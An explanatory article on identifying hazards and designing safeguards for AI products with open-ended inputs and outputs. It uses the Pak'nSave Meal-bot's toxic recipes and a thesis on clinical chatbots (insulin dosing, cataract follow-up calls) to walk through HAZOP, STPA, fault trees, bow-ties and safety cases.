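# Hazard identification and barrier design for AI products with open-ended inputs and outputs

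## Hazards, barriers and open-ended products

Hazard identification means finding out how a product could hurt someone before it does. Barrier design means creating safeguards to stop that harm. Engineers developed both in chemical plants, aviation and machinery, where a team can list every valve and setting and most of the ways a part can break. Many AI products have too many possible inputs and outputs to list. For example, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more text) accepts almost any sentence and can return almost any other. Its makers still have to work out what could go wrong and what will stop it.

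A supermarket's recipe tool shows the difficulty on a small scale.

### The Savey Meal-bot

The New Zealand chain Pak'nSave launched its Savey Meal-bot on 8 June 2023. Customers typed in three or more leftover ingredients, and a generative model wrote a recipe from them, adding "a few basic pantry staples", according to the launch page, PAK'nSAVE's *Savey Meal-bot* (2023). Staff at the chain's Thames store tried the tool before the public. A month after launch, the parent company, Foodstuffs, reported in *PAK'nSAVE Savey Meal-bot* (2023) that more than 33,000 people had used it and that they entered potatoes most often, then carrots and cheese.

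By August some customers were entering items that weren't food. Liam Hehir, a political commentator, entered water, ammonia and bleach and got back a recipe for a drink called "Aromatic Water Mix", with advice to serve it chilled. Bleach and ammonia react to form chloramine, a toxic gas. Newshub's *Pak'nSave's AI Meal-bot suggests recipes for toxic gas and poisonous meals* (2023) reports that other users received recipes for a sandwich of ant-poison jelly and a dish of bread slices coated in methanol, glue and turpentine.

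Nobody appears to have eaten or drunk any of it. *Incident 594* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of such events, lists the harmed party only as "potential users". An annotator there classified the case as misuse because people had to enter inedible items on purpose, but an automatic classification on the same record lists the AI as the main cause.

Foodstuffs took the same view as the annotator. In a statement to Gizmodo for *Supermarket AI Offers Recipe for Mom's Famous Mustard Gas*, a spokesperson complained that some people had used the tool "inappropriately and not for its intended purpose". The company also told Newshub that it had built in safeguards during development, including rules against items that are not ingredients. Users had to confirm that they were at least 18 and that they wanted recipes, and a notice warned them that no human reviewed the results. The rules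 plainly failed to block bleach. Some rules may have been in place, since the bot did not recognise most of what Newshub's own reporters entered, but the company may already have been tightening them by then.

The changes Foodstuffs made afterwards are less certain than the incident itself. In public it promised only to keep "fine-tuning" its controls. *AI Meal Planner*, in the Museum of Failure's catalogue of failed products, reports that programmers replaced the free-text box with a fixed list of real supermarket items. In the Boing Boing forum thread *Supermarket chain's AI meal planner recommends recipes for “poison bread sandwiches” and chlorine gas*, one poster likewise could no longer type ingredients and had to select from a small list, while another found that the app refused to go on after an "invalid" entry. The company may have made both changes, one after the other. PAK'nSAVE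 retired the tool on 28 March 2025, after 144,000 visits and about 88,300 unique recipes.

### Harm, hazard, hazardous situation, barrier

Safety engineers have established terms for the parts of this story. The usual reference is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. In this story, the harm is burned lungs. For software, it is useful to also count damage to other things of value, such as privacy. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance in which someone is exposed to a hazard, such as when a person with bleach and ammonia under the sink reads the recipe and believes it.

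Practice differs on whether to call the gas or the recipe the hazard. ISO 14971, the standard for medical-device risk, lists incorrect information as an example of a hazard. Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation* explains that many companies prefer a narrower usage, because words on a display injure nobody directly and are only a link in a chain of causes. The wider usage is more practical for software that produces only text, because the recipe is the last thing in the chain that the maker controls. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the same reason for drawing a system's boundary around what its designers can influence. For example, a nuclear plant's engineers can control the release of radioactive material but not the wind. Under the wider usage, the dangerous recipe is the hazard, and the chloramine comes later in the sequence.

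A barrier is anything between a cause and a harm that stops the sequence or limits its effect. A rule that rejects bleach is a preventive barrier because it acts before the dangerous recipe exists. A poison-helpline number beside the recipe would be a mitigating barrier.

The same guide is relevant to the company's complaint about misuse. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as any use that the supplier did not intend but that results from readily predictable human behaviour, and designers are to plan for it as they plan for the intended use. In 2023 it was predictable that people would type silly things into a text box on a public website. The store trial would not have revealed this problem, because employees who want a good dinner enter ordinary ingredients such as chicken and rice. Comparing the product with similar ones, as ISO/IEC also recommend, might have revealed it. According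 to The Grocer's *How's this recipe for a refreshing drink?*, ChatGPT advised one user against combining the ingredients of the Aromatic Water Mix. One reply is weak evidence about ChatGPT, but it shows that someone on the project could have thought to test such ingredients.

ISO/IEC also rank the remedies. Designers should first remove the hazard by changing the product itself, then add guards, and only then rely on information for the user, which must not replace the other two. This order is based on experience that guards fail or people defeat them, and that people ignore instructions. The age confirmation and the notice about unreviewed recipes are information for the user, the lowest-ranked remedy. The rule against non-ingredients was a guard. A fixed list of foods changes the design, because users then cannot enter bleach.

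### Counting inputs, or starting from harms

A team might try to find the dangerous cases by going through the inputs. Suppose a shopper chooses 5 items out of 1,000. The number of possible choices is

C(1000, 5) = (1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 trillion.

A complete test would take about 260,000 years at one recipe a second. All 88,300 recipes that the Meal-bot ever wrote would cover roughly one in 93 million of the possible choices. Free text adds even more possible inputs, since users can include misspellings, brand names, quantities and remarks such as "the chicken is a bit old". The bot may also produce different recipes from the same ingredients.

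An analyst who starts from the injury has far fewer cases to check. For a recipe tool, the list of physical harms is short: poisoning, burns and allergic reactions. Working back from poisoning, the analyst soon reaches household chemicals. Removing bleach from the 1,000 items eliminates about 41 billion of the five-item choices. Working back further leads to substances that become dangerous together, which gives the team a reason to check pairs that the inputs alone would not have given. The 1,000 items make only 499,500 pairs, which a program can compare with a table of known reactions.

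Other harms don't involve bleach. Gizmodo found that the bot sometimes added ingredients that nobody had entered, such as bread or milk. Added milk is a hazard for a person with a milk allergy, and checking the customer's list would not reveal it. Leftovers may also be spoiled. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) includes a fuller set of such routes to harm in its instructions for a model that judges cooking advice. Besides toxic chemicals, the instructions cover misidentified mushrooms and berries, unsafe canning and thawing, undercooked meat and cross-contamination. The list is rightly prefaced with "including but not limited to", because the routes to a harm can be open-ended even when the set of harms is not.

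Leveson and Thomas recommend keeping the top level of the analysis small. Analysts name the losses that the people concerned will not accept, then the system states that could lead to them. If they list more than about seven to ten states, they should merge some. They then invert each state into a requirement, so "the planner shows a recipe that contains a poison" becomes "the planner must not show a recipe that contains a poison". A short list is easy to review, and a reviewer can notice what is missing.

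Starting from harms does not make the usual risk calculation workable, though. In conventional probabilistic analysis, total yearly risk is a sum over all adverse events, R = Σ fᵢcᵢ, where fᵢ is the yearly frequency of event i and cᵢ is the damage it does. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, argue that this formula is impractical for products that contain language models, because nobody can list all the events or quantify many of them. Grouping events under a harm such as "poisoning" shortens the sum, but the frequency of poisoning is still unknown.

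### Bounded and unbounded products

An input or output is unbounded when the possibilities are too many and too varied to list or test one by one (US medical-device regulators use the term "unbounded outputs"). A product's inputs and outputs can each be bounded or unbounded, which gives four kinds of product. How much a team can cover by enumeration depends on the kind of product.

A product can be tested completely when its inputs and outputs are both bounded. Rule-based chatbots, for example, follow a fixed decision tree from set inputs to set replies, and Flathers, Dwyer and colleagues point out in *Contextualizing Clinical Benchmarks* that a tester can test every path. Because the inputs are fixed, these chatbots cope badly with people whose wording doesn't match them.

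The judge of cooking advice in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* can receive any request and any answer, but it must return one of three labels: UNSAFE, SAFE or DEGENERATE (for gibberish). Three labels allow six kinds of mistake, so an analyst can list them all. The worst is labelling dangerous advice SAFE, which an analyst can identify as a hazard in advance without being able to predict which inputs will cause it.

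The Meal-bot with a fixed list of foods is the reverse case, with a bounded input and an unbounded output. If each customer picked three items from a list of 100, there would be 161,700 possible inputs, and a program could submit them all in about two days at one a second. Each input would still produce free text that could contain a wrong oven temperature or an unlisted ingredient such as egg, and the same input could produce different text on a second run.

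At its launch in June 2023 the Meal-bot was open on both sides, as general chatbots are.

An upgrade can change a product from one with fixed outputs to one with open-ended outputs, even if its name stays the same. Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders offered by the American charity NEDA, began as a rule-based system. An upgrade then added generative AI, allegedly without the knowledge of the researchers behind Tessa, and Flathers and colleagues recount that it gave users diet content. Any earlier testing of Tessa's replies no longer applied, because the new replies did not come from a fixed list.

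### Five methods

Safety engineers have several established ways to search for hazards and arrange barriers against them. The five below differ mainly in where the analyst begins.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each part of a system can fail, traces the effects of each failure and rates them to produce a ranked table. For the Meal-bot, the parts might be the ingredient box, the model and the page that displays the recipe. The method suits pumps and relays, but it has trouble with the bleach recipe because no part broke. As designed, the box passed on the text and the model wrote a recipe from it.

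A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) begins with the flows between parts. A group applies guidewords such as "no", "less" and "other than" to each flow and lists the resulting deviations with their causes and consequences. Gutfraind and Bier describe it as a way to prompt analysts to think of what could go wrong. A group that applies "other than" to the flow of ingredients from customer to model would think of something other than food within the first few minutes. If it applies "less" to the recipe on its way back, it would think of too short a cooking time.

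System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) begins with losses and hazards, then models the product as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists four cases, in which the controller fails to give a needed command, gives one it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late. The analyst turns each answer into a constraint, such as that the planner shall not show a recipe when an ingredient is poisonous, and then looks for scenarios that would break it. The method is attractive for software because it can find hazards that arise without any component failing. Leveson and Thomas describe rental cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. On a ferry in Washington state, the device disabled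 every such car, and tow trucks had to clear the decks. Leveson and Thomas also report that in comparisons STPA found everything the older methods found and more, at less cost. They are the method's leading advocates, so readers may want independent confirmation.

Fault tree analysis begins with one unwanted event and works back through its causes, joining them with AND gates (all the causes must occur) and OR gates (any one is enough). It yields the combinations of causes that suffice for the event. If the causes are independent and have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it also yields a probability:

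AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

When all the probabilities are small, the OR result is close to their plain sum.

A bow-tie diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The analyst places preventive barriers on the lines from the causes to the event, and mitigating barriers on the lines from the event to the consequences. The diagram then shows what protects each path and which paths have no barriers. For example, if the event is "a dangerous recipe appears on the screen", the rule against non-ingredients sits on the line from "customer enters bleach", but the line from "model adds milk" has no barrier.

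### A fault tree for the meal planner

Take as the top event that someone swallows or breathes something harmful because of a Meal-bot recipe. Four basic events are enough for a rough tree:

- A: a customer enters a poisonous household item.
- B: the rule against non-ingredients lets the item through.
- C: the model writes a dangerous recipe from ordinary food, such as chicken with too short a cooking time.
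- D: somebody makes the recipe and consumes it.

A and B meet at an AND gate, because a poison gets into a recipe only if someone enters it and the rule misses it. That pair and C meet at an OR gate, since either route puts a dangerous recipe on the screen. The OR gate and D then meet at a final AND gate under the top event. Writing each letter for its probability,

P = [1 − (1 − AB)(1 − C)] × D.

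No published figures exist for these, so the values here are invented. Let A be 1 in 100, B 1 in 2, C 1 in 1,000 and D 1 in 10. Then P is about 6 in 10,000 recipes. If the company improves its rule until it misses only 1 poison in 100, P falls to about 1.1 in 10,000. That is a fivefold reduction, so improving the rule looks like the obvious investment.

But D depends on the other factors. Someone who types "bleach" as a joke knows the drink is poisonous, while someone who types "chicken, rice, peas" is making dinner. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the people joking drinks the result and half of the people making dinner eat theirs. The poison route now contributes 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.0001, or 5 in 10 million, and the ordinary-food route contributes 0.001 × 0.5, or 5 in 10,000. The ordinary-food route contributes a thousand times as much, so the improved rule makes almost no difference to the total. The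 order reverses whenever people are far more willing to eat the ordinary recipes than the absurd ones, so most of the danger may well have been in ordinary recipes that nobody thought worth a screenshot.

Alexander (2026), a safety researcher at the University of York, takes roughly this view of such diagrams in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*. He calls the validity of the probability at the top of a fault tree "deeply questionable" in many cases, and sees the value in what the analysts learn while building the tree. Here, the 6 in 10,000 is worthless as a forecast, but building the tree was useful because it raised the question of who actually eats the food.

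### What counts as a barrier

Five weak measures in a row on a bow-tie diagram can look like deep protection. Process safety, which deals with fires, explosions and toxic releases at chemical and oil plants, therefore sets conditions that a measure must meet to count as a barrier. The Center for Chemical Process Safety and the Energy Institute wrote joint guidance on bow-ties, and *More Effective Bow Ties and Better Siting and Layout of Facilities* (2017) summarises its central requirement: a barrier must be "effective, independent and auditable". Effective means that the barrier, when it works, can by itself stop the named cause from leading to the unwanted event. Independent means that neither the cause nor the failure of another barrier disables it. Auditable means that someone can check that it is there and working. A complete barrier must also detect the problem, decide and act, so a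 shut-off valve counts only together with the sensor and controller that close it.

Many makers of AI products first try an instruction in the prompt, the text that the software sends to the model with each request. For a meal planner, the instruction might be "use only edible ingredients and refuse anything poisonous". The Foodstuffs statement leaves open whether its rules took this form. Such an instruction is easy to add and probably helps, but as a barrier it does poorly on all three conditions.

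The instruction is not reliably effective, because it is only one of the influences on the model's output. Flathers and colleagues note that a model's response can depend on the phrasing of the request, the earlier conversation and the random seed, a number that controls the randomness in generation. An instruction that works for "bleach" may fail for a brand name, or for "bleach" on the next attempt.

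Independence is the most serious problem of the three. The model that might write the dangerous recipe is also the one that has to follow the instruction, so if it does not connect a product name with poison, it will neither leave the product out nor refuse. The customer can also argue against the instruction, because the model receives the customer's text alongside it. Adding a second instruction helps little, since whatever defeats one is likely to defeat the other, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

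An auditor cannot tell what effect the sentence has by reading it, so it has to be tested on a sample of requests. If a team submits n suitable test requests and sees no failure, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, so 3,000 tests without a failure support a claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a tool that handled 88,300 such requests would still fail about 88 times. The claim holds only for requests like those tested, and only until the supplier updates the model.

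The fixed list of foods is much more effective against bleach. If the list contains only food and the software accepts nothing else, bleach cannot enter, whatever the model was trained on or the customer writes, and one employee can read the whole list in an afternoon. But a barrier's effectiveness depends on the hazard. The list does nothing about undercooked chicken or an added egg, and the forum poster who encountered it still got a recipe for "Cheesy Bacon Coffee Bites". Those hazards arise in the output, so the barrier against them has to be a separate program that checks the finished recipe against the customer's allergies and safe cooking temperatures, and withholds it if they conflict. Alexander describes this as building a wider system around the generative tool, and warns that it may be more like writing custom software than using a bought program. Even then, there are limits on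 what a filter can catch, and some of them are provable.

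## Clinical conversation agents with free input and fixed output

Many clinical chatbots accept any sentence but can only do a few things in reply, so they are a good place to try the older hazard methods on open-ended input. Aftab's (2025) doctoral thesis at the University of York, *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, analyses two of them. One is a prototype that calculates insulin doses in pregnancy, and the other is a telephone agent that hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) use to check on patients after cataract surgery. Both convert the patient's words into one of a small set of meanings and then follow rules, without using a large language model.

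### A chatbot that calculates insulin doses

Gestational diabetes develops in pregnancy when hormones from the placenta interfere with the body's use of insulin. Some patients manage it with diet and exercise, and others need injections. Aftab's prototype asks the patient for her weight and trimester in a text chat and applies a formula:

total daily insulin (units) = weight (kg) × k

The factor k is 0.7 in the first trimester, 0.8 in the second and 0.9 in the third. A 70 kg patient in her third trimester should therefore get 70 × 0.9 = 63 units.

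Three components handle each message in turn. An understanding model, trained on example sentences, labels the message with an intent (such as "gives her weight") and extracts the number. A dialogue manager decides the next step and runs the formula once it has both values. A response generator picks a reply template and fills in the dose. A tester can check the formula completely, but the formula uses whatever number the understanding model passes on. A nurse in a clinic might question an odd weight, but no nurse reviews what patients tell the chatbot. Aftab notes that a flaw in the chatbot would recur for every patient whose wording triggers it.

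### HAZOP on a conversation

In the chemical plants for which engineers devised HAZOP in the 1970s, "more" temperature suggests an overheated vessel, and "reverse" flow suggests liquid running back up a pipe. A conversation has no temperature, so the analyst has to decide what the guidewords apply to. Aftab used a variant for robots that work close to people. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, takes the quantities from diagrams in UML, a standard notation for describing software. For a conversation, the procedure has four steps:

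1. Draw the conversation as a sequence diagram, in which the patient and the chatbot are vertical lines and the messages are arrows between them, in time order.
2. Take each message in turn, and consider its place in the order, its timing, its sender and receiver, any condition attached to it, and its contents.
3. Apply each guideword that suits that attribute, and write down the deviation it suggests.
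4. For each deviation that makes sense, record the causes, the effect on the conversation, the effect on the patient, the worst-case severity and a recommendation.

The insulin chatbot has only one task, so Aftab drew one diagram of a conversation that goes well. These are the main deviations that the guidewords then produced:

| Message | Guideword | Deviation | Cause | Effect on the patient | Severity |
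|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Less | 7 instead of 70 | Model extracts the wrong number | Blood sugar too high or too low | Major |
| Weight | As well as | "Tired" taken as a new request | Patient adds something unasked | Confusion, no dose | Major |
| Weight | Other than | Pounds taken as kilograms | No imperial units in the training data | Gross overdose | Catastrophic |
| Trimester | More | Wrong trimester | Model extracts the wrong value | Blood sugar too high or too low | Major |
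| Dose | No | No dose appears | Error in the dialogue manager | Blood sugar too high or too low | Major |
| Dose | Less | Wrong dose | Calculation error, or an earlier error passed on | Blood sugar too high or too low | Major |

The severities come from an NHS scale that runs from minor to catastrophic. Aftab did not rate likelihood at this stage because a prototype has no record of use to base a rating on.

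The guidewords help the analyst find cases that nobody would think of unprompted. Aftab doubts that a less formal review would have found the pounds error. Guiochet's list also includes "part of", which suggests another case for British patients. Someone who answers "eleven stone two" weighs about 71 kg, but if the model keeps only the eleven, the formula gives 9.9 units in the third trimester instead of about 64.

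### Pounds read as kilograms

A 70 kg patient weighs about 154 pounds. If she types "154" and the chatbot treats the number as kilograms, the formula gives 154 × 0.9 = 138.6 units, 2.2 times the correct dose. An overdose that large can cause severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). A wrong trimester does limited damage by comparison. In the worst case, where the first trimester is mistaken for the third, the formula gives the same patient 63 units instead of 49, an excess of 29 per cent.

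Aftab entered the pounds error in a hazard log, the record that engineers keep of each hazard, its rating and the barriers against it. The log merges all the deviations into two hazards. H01 is an incorrect dose, which is catastrophic because its worst case is the pounds error. H02 is a failure to give any dose, which is major. Five requirements then address H01 through the patient's input:

- The chatbot states the unit when it asks for the weight.
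- It repeats the weight and trimester, and calculates nothing until the patient confirms them.
- The understanding model extracts both values with an F1 score of at least 95 per cent on representative test data. (F1 combines the share of true values that the model finds with the share of its findings that are right.)
- The model detects when it is uncertain.
- The training and test data include imperial units.

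The dose depends on two values. If the model meets the 95 per cent target for each, and the errors are independent, it gets both right in about 90 per cent of conversations (0.95 × 0.95). About one patient in ten would then get a wrong dose or none, unless something catches the error. The confirmation step therefore has to provide most of the protection.

### Confirmation as a barrier

The software can enforce a confirmation step, because the dialogue manager can block the formula until the patient confirms the value. An auditor can check the logs to see that the step took place. The step also involves the one person who knows the right answer. If the model turns 70 into 7, the patient sees "7 kg" and can object. If the model misreads one value in ten and nine in ten of the affected patients object, one dose in a hundred will be wrong.

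Confirmation works much less well against the pounds error. The patient typed 154, so "You weigh 154, is that right?" looks correct to her. Under Aftab's requirement, the chatbot must confirm the extracted values but need not repeat the unit. Even "154 kg" may not help, since a patient who overlooked the word "kilograms" in the question may overlook "kg" in the confirmation. Her inattention would then be a common cause of failure in both barriers. A better confirmation would convert the figure to stone, because most women who weigh 11 stone would notice that 24 stone is wrong.

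The understanding model also has to interpret the reply to the confirmation. That reply is free text, such as "Yes, well, no, that was before Christmas", so the model may misread the correction as it misread the weight. A pair of buttons would avoid this.

The chatbot needs only a weight and a trimester, so a form with a weight field, a choice of units and a due date could replace the whole chat without any language model. ISO/IEC's order of remedies puts such a design change ahead of any guard. Aftab did not find this change through HAZOP, probably because the method examines the design on the diagram for possible deviations. An analyst has to ask separately whether the product needs free text.

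### The goal that Aftab left open

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aftab drew the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram that splits a top claim into smaller claims until evidence directly supports each one. Aftab's top claim is that the chatbot is acceptably safe for calculating a patient's total daily dose. It splits into one claim per hazard, and the claim about incorrect doses splits again into one claim per requirement. Test reports support the claims about calculation and extraction.

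The test report for the calculation is also meant to show that the software rejects weights outside a plausible clinical range. This range check is plainly a good idea, but it first appears here. The requirement with the same number covers only thorough testing of the formula, which leaves a gap in the traceability that Aftab values in the method.

The range check cannot catch a wrong value that is plausible. Suppose it accepts weights from 40 to 180 kg. It rejects 7 but accepts 154, because some patients weigh 154 kg. Every patient between 40 and 82 kg who answers in pounds would give a number inside the range. Lowering the upper limit enough to catch most of them would exclude heavier patients, who also need insulin. A range check cannot catch a wrong trimester, since all three values are plausible.

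Aftab left undeveloped the claim that the understanding model manages its own uncertainty, because the chatbot had no uncertainty detector and so there was no evidence to support it. The notation marks an undeveloped claim with a hollow diamond. A model can be wrong with high confidence, and if the wrong value is within the plausible range and the patient confirms it, nothing else stops the dose.

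Aftab had built such a detector in a separate experiment, for a model that sorts sentences into 25 medical symptoms. The model labelled 99.4 per cent of 1,000 unseen medical sentences correctly. But a classifier like this divides all its probability among its existing labels and has no label for "none of these", so it labelled a question about a microwave's warranty "skin issue".

To measure uncertainty, Aftab ran each sentence through the model 100 times and switched off a random 70 per cent of the units in some layers each time. If the model has learned the relevant pattern well, the remaining units still agree. If it is guessing, the answers scatter. Averaging the 100 results gives a probability pᵢ for each label i, and the entropy of those probabilities measures the scatter:

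H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Three labels with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of about 0.11, while three equally likely labels have an entropy of about 1.10. In the experiment, the average entropy was 0.098 for medical sentences and 2.025 for 1,000 sentences on other subjects. Aftab proposes a monitor that asks the patient to rephrase, or calls in a clinician, whenever the entropy exceeds a threshold.

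The gap between the averages is large, but it does not show how many unfamiliar sentences would fall below a particular threshold. A more basic problem is that those sentences were about wifi, casinos and phone batteries, whereas "154" is a normal answer to a question about weight. Nothing in that answer would make the model uncertain, because only the patient knows the missing unit. Aftab presents uncertainty detection as a last defence against such errors. It would probably help with garbled or off-topic messages, but the bare number would still get through, so changing the question or the form looks like the better remedy.

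### The number of deviations

Critics of HAZOP complain that deviations multiply. Guiochet's tables contain 29 combinations of attribute and guideword for a single message, so a conversation of six messages has up to 174. For a factory robot with 91 messages, the analyst considered 1,397 message deviations, of which 589 had a meaningful interpretation and 274 led to a recommendation. Conditions on the robot's tasks added 297 deviations, and the whole study listed 21 hazards, about one for every 80 deviations. For a later factory robot, only 87 of 2,196 message deviations had a meaningful interpretation. Many rows also repeat each other. In a study of a robotic walking aid, the same hazard, a patient losing balance without falling, came up 70 times in the analysis of messages.

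Guiochet replies that no combinatorial explosion occurred. Each of the three robot studies took one analyst less than half a month, and repetition does little harm when the aim is a list of hazards. For the walking aid, the method identified every hazard found in an earlier expert workshop and others the workshop had missed, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff in an emergency.

This is a fair defence for systems with a limited number of scenarios. The three studies needed between 9 and 16 sequence diagrams each, and the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of messages in them. An unscripted conversation can follow far more paths. If an agent can ask about five symptoms in any order, there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, even if nobody changes the subject. The method also considers deviations one at a time, whereas the insulin overdose combines two,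 a misread weight and a careless confirmation. The 1,397 deviations in the factory study make about 975,000 pairs.

### Hinata, a telephone agent for cataract patients

Aftab chose a simpler method related to HAZOP for the second system, which the thesis calls by the pseudonym Hinata. Hinata telephones patients after cataract surgery, a call that a nurse or optometrist would otherwise make. It checks the patient's identity and asks about five symptoms: marked redness, severe pain, disturbed vision, new floaters and flashing lights. It uses the answers to decide whether the patient needs a clinical review. Speech recognition turns the patient's words into text, and the rest of the system works much like the insulin chatbot.

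The method, SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), looks at flows of information and has five guidewords:

- Omission: the information never arrives. For example, the field for eye pain stays empty.
- Commission: information arrives that nobody needed, such as a reply out of context.
- Early: the human supervisor enters a decision before the patient's summary is ready.
- Late: a network delay holds up a referral.
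- Value: the information arrives on time but is wrong, such as "no pain" for a patient in pain.

Aftab first drew data-flow diagrams, which show where information enters a system, which processes change it and where the system stores it. One diagram shows Hinata as a single box between the patient and the hospital's review screen, and a second shows the components inside that box. The analyst works backwards from the outputs and applies the guidewords to each flow. The tables in the thesis cover 14 flows and contain 35 deviations, few enough for one person to review in a day. Aftab withheld other parts of the analysis for confidentiality.

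The tables can be used to trace an error through the system. For example, if a patient describes flashing lights as "sparkles" and the training data has no such phrase, the understanding model may choose the wrong intent. The field for flashing lights would then hold the wrong value, and the system would automatically decide not to refer her. Flashing lights can be a sign of a detaching retina, and the patient can lose much of her sight if treatment comes late. Aftab found that most of the dangerous failures began in the understanding model, as in the insulin chatbot.

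The hazard log has four entries: under-referral, over-referral, late referral and mistaking one patient for another. In workshops, developers and clinicians rated the likelihood of all four as low. They rated the severity of over-referral as minor, because a needless visit causes worry and takes up staff time. They rated the severity of the other three as major.

Aftab calculates risk scores by multiplying severity by likelihood, which gives 4 × 2 = 8 for under-referral and 2 × 2 = 4 for over-referral. But the NHS matrix printed in the thesis is a lookup grid with scores from 1 to 5, in which the two hazards score 3 and 1. Aftab's conclusions still match the grid scores, since a 3 means an undesirable risk that needs reduction where practical and a 1 needs no further action. However, someone who looked up Aftab's 4 in the printed key would conclude that action on over-referral was mandatory.

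### Human review and the other barriers

The low likelihood of under-referral depends on the barriers. The understanding model must recognise at least 90 per cent of reports of critical symptoms, so it may miss up to one in ten. To reduce missed reports to one in a thousand, the remaining barriers must catch 99 per cent of those the model misses. Hinata asks again about key symptoms during the call and reads back a summary for the patient to confirm. This confirmation should work better than the insulin chatbot's, since patients know whether their eye hurts and don't have to check units. It is weaker if the patient doesn't know what a floater is.

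Human review is the last barrier. Aftab describes it as mandatory, but two reviewers check a call only when the AI is uncertain or the call falls into a routine sample, so they see a confident error only if it is sampled. If they sample a share s of the confident calls and notice a share d of the errors in them, the share of confident errors that escapes is 1 − sd. With invented values of 10 per cent for s and 90 per cent for d, 91 per cent escape. At that rate, the review does very little to stop confident wrong readings, the error that worried Aftab most in the insulin chatbot.

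The reviewers also depend on the transcript. If speech recognition drops the word "not", the understanding model and the reviewer receive the same wrong sentence. Reviewers can listen to the recording if the patient has consented, but they have little reason to if the transcript makes sense. The safety case argues that each component's contribution to this hazard is under control and asserts that the components function independently. The SHARD tables are evidence against this independence, because they list speech-recognition errors as a possible source of errors in understanding.

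Supervisors can also cause harm, because their entries take priority over the automatic decision and a mistaken one can cancel a correct referral. Aftab identified this hazard with SHARD by drawing the supervisor's input as another flow and applying the same guidewords to it. The recommendations include locking the input fields until the summary is ready, warning a supervisor who has entered nothing, and showing the symptoms Hinata identified before the supervisor submits. Showing the symptoms guards against slips, but a busy supervisor may simply agree with them.

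### What the staff thought

Aftab interviewed three people who knew Hinata. The interview with its chief technology officer lasted about 40 minutes, and a joint interview with two clinical staff lasted about 30. They considered the hazards realistic. The technology officer summarised the hazards as sending back too many patients or too few, and the medical director wanted to add that the right people should reach the right place. The technology officer said of a 95 per cent confidence threshold that "even then, it's not guaranteed", and thought a good spread of training data was the most fundamental requirement. Both the technology officer and the clinical staff saw a human as the final fallback. The medical director valued the safety case as a "governance wrapper" that helps a board to be sure it has reduced the risks.

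These interviews are modest evidence. The technology officer had helped to design the system, and the 90 per cent targets that the interview confirmed had come from earlier work with the same team. The interviews show that insiders recognise the hazards, but insiders are poorly placed to notice a hazard that everyone has missed. Aftab acknowledges that the sample was small and included no patients, who might have commented on being telephoned by a machine.

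### When the replies are free too

The method is manageable for Hinata because open-ended speech enters at one point and comes out as one of a few intents. The analyst doesn't need to list every way of describing flashing lights, because a single row, "value: incorrect intent", covers all misunderstandings. Everything after that point is finite: five symptoms, a set of templates and a decision to refer or not. The analyst can use the row to identify what to measure and what a failure would lead to, but the team still has to use test sentences to measure how often misunderstandings happen.

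A large language model removes the second half of this advantage because its replies are not fixed. For a freely written reply, "value" means that the reply is wrong in some way, and the consequences could be almost anything. Aftab leaves such systems to future work but expects the broad categories of failure to still apply, with additions such as invented facts and malicious prompts.

*MATRIX* (Lim, He and colleagues, 2025), from the clinical-AI company Ufonia and the University of York, applies SHARD to expected behaviours instead of data flows. The team listed 17 types of patient input, such as small talk or an emergency outside the agent's scope, and 28 things the agent should do in response. They then applied guidewords to those behaviours and identified 40 hazardous scenarios. The list stays finite even though the possible replies are not, because a scenario such as "fails to give emergency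 advice" covers every wording of that failure.

The failure still has to be recognised in free text, and Lim and colleagues used another language model to do this. They wrote 80 safe conversations, had a model insert hazards to make 160 unsafe versions, and compared automated judges with ten clinicians. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 99.9 per cent of the unsafe conversations, against 95 per cent for the clinicians. Both wrongly flagged about 16 per cent of the safe ones. The result is impressive, but the test covered only 8 of the 17 input types, and its hazards were inserted on purpose. It shows that a judge can find listed hazards, but not that the list of 40 is complete.

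Such a list may well miss interruptions. Most tests of clinical agents assume that patients wait their turn. In *When Patients Cut In* (2026), Ellis, Hazel and colleagues reviewed 35 real follow-up calls that an AI agent made to cataract patients, and found overlapping speech at a safety-critical moment in 20 of them. They then simulated interruptions with four language models, with extended reasoning turned off because a telephone agent has to answer in about a second.

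In one test, the patient asked about sensitivity to light and changed the subject before the agent had finished its answer, which included advice on when to seek help. None of the four models delivered the full advice in any of the 30 trials. Without the interruption, three of them never failed and the fourth failed 4 times. When the patient only said "okay, thanks" in the middle of the answer, the failure rate ranged from 23 to 100 per cent. In another test, the patient said "no" before the agent had finished asking about redness, and the agents never properly asked the question in 37 to 83 per cent of trials. In the real calls, only 3 of the 27 overlaps were changes of subject, but 17 were of the milder kind, in which the patient responds to an early part of the answer as if it were complete.

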